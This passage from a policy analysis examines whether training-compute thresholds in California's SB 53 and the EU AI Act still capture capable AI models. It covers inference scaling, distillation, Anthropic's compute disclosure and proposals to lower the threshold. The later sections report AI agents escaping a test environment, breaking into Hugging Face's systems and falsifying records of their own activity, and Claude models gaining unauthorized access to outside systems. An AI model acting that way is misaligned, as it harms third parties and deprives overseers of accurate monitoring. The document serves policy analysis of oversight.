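| 1.0 | 10^28 FLOP | 10 times | 100 times |

The model's equivalent training compute is a hundred times larger with the highest coefficient than with the lowest. Even with the lowest, it reaches California's threshold, and the model needs at most a hundredfold increase in inference to match one trained at Europe's threshold. The exact coefficient therefore matters less than whether the formula still holds at 100 or 10,000 times the usual inference.

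Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that, for most capabilities, two to three extra orders of magnitude of inference compute save about two orders of magnitude of training compute, after which performance levels off. For maths and coding, they estimate that five to six extra orders save three to four. On these estimates, Ord's model would stop improving on most tasks at about the level of a 10^26 model, however much more inference it had. Villalobos also co-wrote one of the two sources for Ord's range, so the estimates are not independent.

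*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a revised version from October, replaces the formula with a range, in which ten times more inference can be worth 3 to 10 times more pretraining. It adds that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude, and it keeps the example of the 10^24 model that performs like a 10^27 one.

### Measurements since the first reasoning models

In 2024, OpenAI's chart for o1 popularized the idea that more inference compute raises capability. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's o3 scored between 76% and 88% on ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, depending on how much compute it used. The o1 family had scored between 8% and 32%. According to the Forethought essay, o3 used up to 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the smallest of that family. But o3 had also received more reinforcement learning, so comparing it with o1 doesn't show how much extra inference compute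 improves a single model.

Later experiments kept the model fixed and changed the budget. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes private hacking tests that AISI and the security company Irregular ran on older and newer models. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs under AISI's limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

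Larger token budgets also improved performance on longer attacks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested seven models on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and required no special skill from the operator. The best run completed 22 steps. AISI reports that in later tests, no model finished the whole attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

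McFadyen and colleagues then tested more than hacking. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five tests, with ten runs per task. The models could submit up to 999 answers per run, and the software summarized older text once it exceeded 130,000 tokens. The table compares scores at evaluators' usual limits with scores at the raised limits. Its last column shows the average gain for each tenfold increase in the limit.

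| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
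| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rose little because the inference budget grew by only 37%, and they were still climbing at the end. HealthBench scores barely changed even though the budget grew more than 600-fold. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the two software tests because it starts from a budget of 1 million tokens, well below the upper limits evaluators already use.

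The averages for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are imprecise. Their reported spread is almost as large as the gain, and FrontierMath contributed only 12 problems. The scoring is also generous because it credits a run if any submitted answer was right, even if the model later submitted a different one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, scores fell on most tests. But they used one simple agent program for everything, and one built for a particular task might score higher.

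Some projects now need far larger inference budgets. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* benchmark, models rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. A model can run the original program and read its documentation, and its version must produce exactly the same output, including on tests the model has never seen. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, missing one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Another run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the same model led the benchmark in June 2026 with 56% of tasks solved, while many other coding tests capped spending at $1 to $10 per task. The programs are open source, so models may have seen the code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorization and doubts that it explains most of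 the results, but could not rule out that possibility.

### Plateaus and costs

The main objection to Ord's argument is that a weak model cannot make use of unlimited inference. The evidence for this is of two kinds, diminishing returns and plateaus, which are easy to confuse. If every doubling of the token budget adds 5 points, returns are diminishing, because each doubling takes twice as many extra tokens as the one before, but a user who can pay for them still gets the next 5 points. A plateau is a stronger limit, because more tokens add nothing.

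*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares published scores on four tests of reasoning and knowledge with the number of tokens each model used. In every release period, performance levelled off as token use increased. At any given token budget, models with more training compute scored higher, so the best results required large amounts of both training compute and tokens.

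AISI's tests found no such plateau on the corporate network, probably in part because the methods differ. Ruiloba Portilla mostly compares different models at whatever number of tokens each happened to use, and a model may write more because it is struggling. AISI gave the same model more tokens and recorded whether it had succeeded yet, a measure that can only rise or stay level. The tasks differ too, since an agent attacking a network gets feedback after every command, unlike a model answering a science question. Ruiloba Portilla also doesn't cover making repeated attempts and selecting among them.

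The same analysis provides a check on Ord's coefficient. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for one of training, which would mean a coefficient of 0.7. But the token counts differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, which gives a coefficient of nearly 0.9. Either figure supports Ord's coefficient over a tenfold gap in training compute, the same gap that separates a 10^24 model from the European threshold. But Ord's example needs a gain of almost three orders of magnitude, which none of these studies demonstrates.

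How much a model gains from more inference compute depends partly on its size. Ruiloba Portilla compares two open models that OpenAI released together, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model scored higher at every setting. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more. These rates of gain are rough because each is based on only two settings, but they fit the idea that small models cannot solve the hardest problems by reasoning for longer.

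The budget at which models stop improving has been rising, however. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the study by McFadyen and colleagues levelled off early, while most of the later ones kept improving at larger budgets. AISI also measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. On its hacking tests, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens extended the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Across the past year's models, the horizon grew about 60% faster at the larger budget than at the smaller one.

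Newer models have not necessarily had more pretraining. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on one base model, much of the ability to use large inference budgets comes from post-training. A developer could then use a modest amount of reinforcement learning to raise the plateau of a model below a reporting threshold. That would make the plateau a weaker safeguard than it looks, although the comparison of OpenAI's two open models suggests that model size still limits performance on hard problems.

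Cost is the other limit. A developer pays for training once but for inference on every task. Suppose Ord's model has 100 billion parameters, so it takes 2×10^11 FLOP per token, and normally answers in 1,000 tokens. With 10,000 times more inference it uses 10 million tokens per answer:

2×10^11 × 10^7 = 2×10^18 FLOP

An Nvidia A100 running at its rated speed would need just under two hours to answer one question this way. Training a larger model of equivalent capability would take 6.3×10^26 FLOP, so extra inference uses less compute until the developer has answered about 300 million questions. The larger model's own inference is small enough here to ignore. The extra inference would be prohibitively expensive for a consumer product with hundreds of millions of users, but much cheaper than training the larger model for someone with a few valuable problems, such as a research group or a team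 of hackers.

Ord makes the same distinction. A developer that raises inference a hundredfold on every task can run only a hundredth as many tasks on the same chips, which reduces a new model's effect on the world. But people who want to do harm may need only a few good answers. Ten million tokens per answer is no longer unusual, since AISI's tests routinely allow several times that. But modern reasoning models already use part of this four-order-of-magnitude increase in ordinary operation, so adding all of it to their published scores would count that part twice.

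Prices are also falling. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of tests falls by a median factor of 73 a year, though the estimates vary widely by score level. If the same rate applied to agents, the $2,600 run would cost about $36 a year later. Part of the decline comes from better-trained small models rather than cheaper computation, so the full decline cannot be counted as extra inference in Ord's formula.

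The plateaus and costs of inference scaling weaken the case against thresholds, as Ord accepts in his October report. Models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be large ones. A threshold fails when someone uses far more inference compute on a model below it than others use on the models above it.

### Feeding better answers back into training

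The uses of extra compute described so far improve individual answers without changing the model. A developer can also make the improvement permanent by running a model with a large inference budget, training the next model to produce the resulting answers directly, and then giving that model the large budget. Ord calls the first step amplification and the second distillation. The previous section's example of distillation used a strong model to train a weaker one, but here the amplified model's answers are used to train its successor, which can end up stronger than the model that began the cycle.

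DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero was a much stronger player with search than its neural network was alone. For each position, the network estimated which moves a good player would choose and how likely the current player was to win. A search program used these estimates to explore possible moves and replies, running the network thousands of times before each move.

The program played 25,000 games against itself in this way. Training then adjusted the network to bring its move estimates closer to the search's choices, and its predictions of who would win closer to the actual results. The improved network guided a better search in the next 25,000 games, and the cycle continued for about 1,160 rounds.

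After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. It levelled off after 40 days at an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, of 5,185. The best humans rate in the low 3,000s. Without any search, the final network rated 3,055, about the level of a professional player, so it had learned much, but far from all, of what the search found.

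Go suits this method because the rules determine who has won. Some language tasks, such as programming and formal proof, can be checked as reliably, but others, such as writing an essay or a business plan, cannot. If the checker accepts bad answers, each round trains the next model to produce more of them.

Developers of language models already use parts of the cycle in reinforcement learning, and Ord mentions reports that OpenAI used many runs of o1 to produce training data for o3. In October 2025, Ord wrote that nobody had yet seen a lab make the full cycle work over many rounds for language models, and took this as a reason for caution. In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla still found only indirect evidence that a lab had done so. Developers were training ever smaller models on more text than the standard scaling laws recommend, which makes inference cheaper, and the cost of generating good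 training data was falling fast. Both trends would help such a cycle, but developers also want cheap inference to serve customers.

A threshold is better at catching this use of inference. Suppose Ord's 10^24 model works on a million problems per round, using 10 million tokens for each. One round takes 2×10^24 FLOP. If the answers stay private, the European guidelines count that compute, and the total reaches 1.1×10^25 in the fifth round. The developer would have to notify the Commission long before it approached AlphaGo Zero's 1,160 rounds. If it spent the same compute answering customers' questions, the total would stay at 10^24.

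### Regulating an object or a use

Pistillo and Villalobos propose fixing the threshold by counting inference compute as well. A regulator would convert a model's extra inference per request into the training compute it replaces, add this to the model's actual training compute, and compare the total with the threshold. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses 10^11 FLOP per request, and a developer raises this to 10^15. They count this increase as equivalent to 100 times more training compute, which brings the model to 10^26 FLOP, over the European threshold.

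The Forethought essay objects that a combined threshold would change what the law regulates. Current thresholds target dangerous models, and a model's training compute is the same whoever holds it and whatever they ask it to do, while its inference compute depends on the user. Suppose a company releases the weights of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. One customer uses it to summarize emails, and another gives it 10 million tokens for each attempt to break into a network. The model would be below the combined threshold for the first customer and above it for the second.

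The law would then have to specify who owes the duties. The developer may not know about the second customer, and cannot notify a regulator before training of a use that somebody invents two years later. The customer knows about the use but lacks the training information that current laws require. The regulator would also need a conversion rate for each kind of task, since extra tokens improve hacking performance a lot but HealthBench scores hardly at all. Pistillo and Villalobos concede that enforcement would be hard for maths and coding, because inference can improve much smaller models at these tasks and hundreds of models exceed even 10^23 FLOP.

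Ord suggests a compromise that would still regulate models. A law could cover every model above 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, plus models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if post-training has prepared them to use a lot of inference. A developer would know before release whether its model met that description. But nearly every serious model now has some training of this kind, so the post-training condition would exclude few models above the lower threshold. Ord also warns that the compromise would blur the clear boundary that makes thresholds attractive.

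*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) proposes regulating inference calls, meaning individual requests to a model, instead of training runs. It rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict these calls and finds that commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. However, none would be adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and the ratings do not cover models that people run on their own hardware. Inspecting individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy in a way that counting training FLOP does not.

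The line between a model and its use is somewhat blurrier than Ord's objection implies. A model's score on a particular test, with a particular agent program and 50 million tokens, is a fact about the model even if most customers never use that many tokens. A regulator could base the duty on that score, which would mean testing capability instead of counting compute. Total inference across all of a developer's agents describes the developer's operations more than any single model.

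## Powerful models below the threshold and the proposal to lower it

Reinforcement learning and inference could let a model below a compute threshold match one above it. Anthropic gave more direct evidence on 4 December 2026 that strong models were below the threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the safety of the company's scaling, wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP. These included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capability, and some had used considerably less compute than that, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

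None of those models is a "frontier model" under California's SB 53. Anthropic is still a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the compute threshold, but that does not make its other models frontier models. The safety framework that a large developer must publish applies to its frontier models, as do the transparency and incident reports. A company can therefore be subject to the whole law but have no obligations under it for most of the models it sells.

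### Anthropic's disclosure

According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish later clarified on Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. Without this clarification, the statement would have meant much less, because California counts those stages and they can now rival pretraining in size. Readers could easily have assumed that the figure excluded them, because Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, had published Anthropic's pretraining loss the same day, and that measure does not depend on reinforcement learning.

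McCandlish named no models, gave no totals and did not explain how Anthropic counts compute. California has no explicit rule on counting the compute used to generate synthetic data or to train a teacher model, so a company that leaves both out may truthfully report a much lower total than one that includes them.

Whether a training run crosses the threshold also depends on its number format. Training software can store each number in 16 bits or in 8, and chips usually perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second. SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations" of any size. A run of 6×10^25 operations in 16-bit format is below the 10^26 threshold, but the same chips running for the same time in 8-bit format would perform about 1.2×10^26 operations and exceed it.

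The statement could also be true if some top Claude models exceeded 10^26. If Anthropic had released eight models, five below the line and three above it, "most" would be accurate even if the three were the strongest. A model that advanced the frontier in February may also be well behind it by December. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI training runs from public information, pointed out in the same LessWrong thread that the wording doesn't rule out Anthropic's biggest models having used more. Nesov thinks this is likely for Opus 5.5 and for Mythos, which Anthropic restricted in April and released to the public in June as Fable 5. The models below the line would then be mid-sized ones, probably Opus 4.5 to 4.8.

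If Nesov is right, a threshold of 10^26 still covers the most capable model at any given time. It misses other models that were the best available when they came out, or the best of their size. This failure is smaller than some readers thought, but California's legislature wanted to track "the very most advanced" systems, and a law that applies to one or two of a leading company's models a year does so only to a limited extent.

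Outsiders can't check the claim, and it suits Anthropic, which has been lobbying for a lower threshold and wants to be seen as efficient. But McCandlish conceded that publishing the information puts the company at a competitive disadvantage, since AI companies normally keep their training compute secret. The threshold Anthropic wants would also put more of its own models under regulation, so a company trying to avoid oversight would have had little reason to make the statement.

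The disclosure also showed how poorly outsiders can place a model relative to the line. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 650 billion active parameters (those used for each token) and 120 tokens of text per parameter. The rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND then gives

6 × (6.5×10^11) × (7.8×10^13) ≈ 3.0×10^26 FLOP

After McCandlish's post, Nesov lowered the guess to 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter:

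6 × (4.5×10^11) × (2.7×10^13) ≈ 7.3×10^25 FLOP

The first figure is three times California's threshold and the second is below it. Both are consistent with the prices and speeds that customers could observe, given slightly different assumptions about how efficiently Anthropic runs its chips. A cloud company that sold the computing time could make a better estimate, but journalists, academics and rival firms could not have known whether SB 53 applied to these models.

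### Why a fixed line ages

McCandlish's explanation is that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms and not only from more compute. "Algorithms" here covers everything about training except the number of operations, such as the design of the model, the choice of training text and the way the software updates the parameters. Researchers often express an improvement as a multiplier, much like the compute-equivalent gain from post-training:

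effective compute = m × C

C is the compute actually used, and m is how many times as much compute the old methods would have needed for the same result. With m = 3, a model trained with 4×10^25 FLOP is as capable as an older model trained with 1.2×10^26. California's law counts only C, so the older model alone exceeds its threshold.

McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its peers, though the company cannot see their figures. If he is right, the same amount of training compute produces a more capable model at Anthropic than at a peer, so a legislature cannot set a single threshold that fits both. Moving the threshold would be enough only if m rose equally for all developers.

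Estimates of m for the newest methods are rough. Nesov puts the improvement that became available during 2026 at about threefold, judging from loss curves that Anthropic and OpenAI published. By that guess, if Fable 5 took 3×10^26 FLOP to train, Anthropic could now train an equally capable model with 10^26 FLOP. The estimate is one outsider's reading of a few charts and covers a single round of improvements, so it is not a measured yearly rate. Ruiloba Portilla's estimate of a 73-fold yearly fall is for a different quantity, the cost of reaching a given test score with existing models.

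The effect on a threshold is easy to work out for any rate. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C(0) / r^t

If the training compute needed for a dangerous capability falls by a factor of r each year, and r is greater than 1, a reporting threshold set at the right level for that capability becomes too high. Lowering the threshold tenfold fixes this until the required compute has also fallen tenfold, which takes log 10 / log r years.

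| Yearly fall in the compute needed (r) | Compute needed after two years, starting from 10^26 FLOP | Time gained by a tenfold lower line |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5×10^25 | 40 months |
| 3 times | 1.1×10^25 | 25 months |
| 5 times | 4×10^24 | 17 months |
| 10 times | 10^24 | 12 months |

McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. Faster progress would put a regulator in a lower row of the table.

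A fixed threshold also covers more models as training runs grow, so a legislature that wants to cover only the few most advanced models should raise it over time. A legislature worried about a particular capability, such as help with a biological weapon, should instead lower it as algorithms improve and accept that it will cover more and more developers. SB 53 uses a single threshold for both purposes.

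backslashN also called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements enforced by monitoring large computing clusters, since less compute is easier to hide. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. If a model at the level of Fable 5 still takes 10^26 FLOP with the newest methods, and its successors take more, a developer can't train such a model on a small hidden cluster. Nesov's reply also partly supports the domestic thresholds, although on his numbers one more round of improvements would put a model like Fable 5 below California's line.

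LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on the expert report that preceded SB 53, had already warned that fixed numerical thresholds were "particularly at risk of becoming obsolete". Earlier versions of the bill had more protection against this risk. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments made to address opponents' concerns excluded models below the compute threshold, raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

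The remaining option is the yearly review of the law's definitions. For the first review, the California Department of Technology stopped taking public comments on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face incident and six months before McCandlish's post. It can still consider both, because the statute directs it to assess "recent evidence and developments" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Under the statute, the definition of frontier model is also meant to apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If Anthropic's account is accurate, the present definition does not do this, and the department has good grounds for saying so.

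### The Hugging Face incident as a test of SB 53

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI, AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. SB 53, in force since the start of the year, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told legislators on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

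The remark leaves unclear which threshold the incident failed to meet. According to IT之家, McCandlish thinks the incident fell outside regulation because of reliance on the compute threshold alone. That threshold could explain the outcome by itself only if both models involved were below it, because the duty covers incidents involving "one or more" of a developer's frontier models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's background paper for the August hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes one model as public and the other as unreleased but gives no training compute for either. Anthropic can't see OpenAI's compute totals. State officials may know more, but their public statements suggest a different reason.

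Even if both models had been far above 10^26, the incident would have struggled to meet the law's definition. The text that AGORA reproduces recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and the result is death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage)
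- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

Nobody has reported a death, an injury or damage on that scale from the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI lost control of its agents for a time, but SB 53 makes loss of control reportable only if someone is hurt.

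The remaining category, deception, requires no injury. According to Mission Local, the research organisation METR later found that the agents had falsified some records of their own activity, which looks like an attempt to defeat monitoring. The law makes an exception for deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability, so the exception arguably doesn't apply. The exception covers only deception, and only in tests meant to provoke it, although Mission Local describes the reporting duty as limited to incidents outside an evaluation. It is harder to determine whether the episode demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". The statute lists both an autonomous cyberattack and escape from a developer's control as routes to catastrophe, but the risk must still be of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. A company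 could reasonably argue either way, and the company makes the initial decision on whether to report.

METR published its findings in late August, after Snow had testified, but the office did not change its position. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which concerns the kind of incident, not training compute. The legislature's background paper describes the reporting duty as covering death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and leaves out deception.

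Being internal did not exempt the test from incident reporting. OpenAI's witness at the hearing said one of the models was an "internal only research prototype", according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). But the duty to report incidents, unlike the duty to publish a transparency report, does not depend on release. The codified section on Counsel Stack requires the state's reporting form to cover whether an incident "was associated with internal use", which would be pointless if internal incidents were exempt. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

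The definition of an incident is therefore the best-supported explanation. The compute threshold may have excluded OpenAI's models as well, and nobody can rule that out without their training totals. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Legislators have little way of finding out, because training totals are secret and companies apply the definition to themselves.

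After the OpenAI case, Anthropic reviewed its own test records and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside organisations' systems. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those either. Given what McCandlish has since disclosed, some of those models may well have been below the compute threshold, but the same injury and damage requirements would also have kept the incidents from being reportable.

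By contrast, Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the OpenAI incident was reportable under the EU AI Act, although similar incidents in future may not be. The EU has both a lower compute threshold and a different definition of a serious incident, so this comparison alone does not show which difference mattered.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident because it had several triggers. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047. In August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (CalMatters, 2026) reports that the state's Attorney General sued the company in November, alleging that its lack of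 safeguards had led to the break-in. A lawsuit can punish a company months after a failure, but an incident report is supposed to reach the state while there is still time to act.

### California's review

Governor Newsom responded in September by ordering a review of the state's AI safety laws. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes. It listed four for the agency to consider:

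- independent verifiers based inside large developers' labs
- independent checks of the documents that developers must file
- a "kill switch" for frontier models
- a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would include loss of control and cover the incidents reported that summer

The last item is consistent with the view that the incident definition was the main gap. The list does not include the compute threshold, although the agency was free to consider issues that were not on the list.

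The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes its recommendations. The state would set baseline safety standards itself, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and expand incident reporting. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

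None of the recommendations in that summary replaces 10^26 with another number. But the baseline standards would apply to "all AI companies", which, taken literally, would make the threshold irrelevant to those standards. They would cover a two-person start-up as well as the Claude models that McCandlish described, so legislators will probably reintroduce some dividing line when they draft the bill. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, likewise treats which companies to cover as something California has yet to decide as it implements SB 53. The proposals, which *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls "sweeping", are not yet law.

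Expanding incident reporting without lowering the compute threshold would still miss incidents involving models below it, because all four kinds of incident in SB 53 involve a frontier model. The table shows whether a developer would have to report an incident like the one at OpenAI, in which the developer loses control of a model but nobody is hurt and the damage is well under $1 billion.

| Change to SB 53 | Model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP | Model trained with 3×10^26 FLOP |
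|---|---|---|
| None | No | Only if the deception clause applies |
| Lower the line to 10^25 | Only if the deception clause applies | Only if the deception clause applies |
| Make loss of control reportable | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes |

Lowering the threshold would not have made the Hugging Face incident clearly reportable, and widening the definition would have done so only if at least one of OpenAI's models was above the threshold.

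### Lowering the line to 10^25

The simplest way to fix the compute threshold is to lower it. When Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025, it called 10^26 a starting point, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for the models of large developers, as IT之家 reports. Lowering the threshold would keep the unit that developers and regulators already use, so the new number would meet the statute's criteria for new definitions as well as the old one did. It would also match the threshold in the EU's AI Act, against which any company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe already has to estimate its compute.

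David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had called for federal legislation. Sacks argued that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), so rules meant for the most advanced systems would also reach smaller firms and independent developers. Well-funded laboratories can more easily afford to comply, so the rules might protect them from competition.

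McCandlish's post, four days later, undercuts the first part of this. If Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, many models that compete at or near the frontier used less than ten times the compute of the proposed threshold. The largest ones may still be close to Sacks's figure. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big model, due to start training in January 2027, will take about 1.5×10^27 FLOP. But a law that applied only to models of that size would not cover most of what Anthropic sells.

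McCandlish responded to concerns about cost by saying that the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because its efficient training puts more of its models between the two thresholds. His reply answers the suspicion that Anthropic wants rules that mainly burden its rivals, but not the concern about fixed costs, since a company with billions in revenue can comply for ten models more easily than a start-up can for one.

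Anthropic's proposal covers only large developers, but its effect on smaller companies would depend on the drafting. If California simply changed 10^26 to 10^25 in its definition of a frontier model, smaller companies would come under the law too. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a model trained with 2×10^25 FLOP would have to provide transparency and incident reports, though it would not have the heavier duties of large developers. If the legislature instead applied the lower threshold only to large developers, the start-up would have no new duties.

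Start-ups can train a model with 10^25 operations. An A100 chip running at 35% of its rated speed would take about 25 million hours to perform that many. At an assumed rental price of $1 an hour, that would cost about $25 million, and newer chips need fewer hours. Sacks therefore has a point against a lower threshold with no revenue condition, although such a threshold would add only light duties for a small company in California. His objection mostly fails against the version Anthropic proposes.

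SB 53's revenue condition counts all revenue of a company and its affiliates, whatever the source. If the compute threshold were lowered to 10^25 FLOP, a bank or carmaker that trained a model with 2×10^25 FLOP for its own customers would become a large frontier developer, with the full set of duties, even if the model were two years behind the best. Sacks didn't raise this side effect. At 10^26, few such companies qualify. The term "large frontier developer" is meant to cover well-resourced companies at the frontier, and the lower threshold would do less to ensure that the companies it covers are at the frontier.

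A new threshold would also start going out of date immediately. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 will take 10^25 by January 2029. If a bill passed in 2027 and took effect in January 2028, the new threshold would be as outdated within a year as the old one was in December 2026. The legislature could write a yearly reduction into the law or give an agency the power to change the threshold, as the EU has done. The legislature removed such a power from SB 53 in 2025.

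Under a lower threshold, a developer's duties would still not depend on how it uses its models. The first section's company with 50,000 research agents would come under SB 53, but it would have the same duties if it ran only one. A competitor that ran 50,000 agents on a model trained with 9×10^24 FLOP would still have no duties under the law.

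## How the law treats models used only inside the developer

Lowering the threshold would bring more models under the law, but it would not change what developers report about the models they use themselves. The laws do address some internal use, although critics of compute thresholds often say they overlook it. California requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their frontier models internally and to send the state summaries. New York has copied this requirement, and there is a good but disputed argument that the EU's AI Act covers models that nobody outside the company can use. But these duties begin only once a model passes the training-compute threshold, and they mostly concern risk assessments. Neither California nor New York requires a developer to report how many agents it runs, what those agents may do, or how much they speed up its research.

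### Months of internal use

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside its organisation, whether or not it later releases the model. The period of internal use before release varies a lot. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it in 2023. METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its launch in August 2025, and OpenAI's staff may have had it for longer.

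| Model | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About six months | March 2023 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | From 24 February 2026 | Announced 7 April 2026, for a small group of cybersecurity partners |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | In heavy use by August 2026 | None planned as of August 2026 |

Anthropic's staff had a Mythos-class model for over three months before ordinary customers got one in June, with the release of Fable 5. The company's unreleased Model 2 is more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff used it for coding, agentic work and generating data. OpenAI also has internal-only models. Andrš notes that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in July's break-in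 at Hugging Face.

The gap between unreleased and released models varies. Model 2 was a smaller step up than Mythos had been from Opus 4.6. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that by November both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Mills relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources and gives no measurements, but one result is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859.

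Many people in the field expect developers to withhold more models from release. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with AI researchers about what labs would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep them internal and a fifth expected public release. One thought companies would never release their base model and would sell cheaper models distilled from it.

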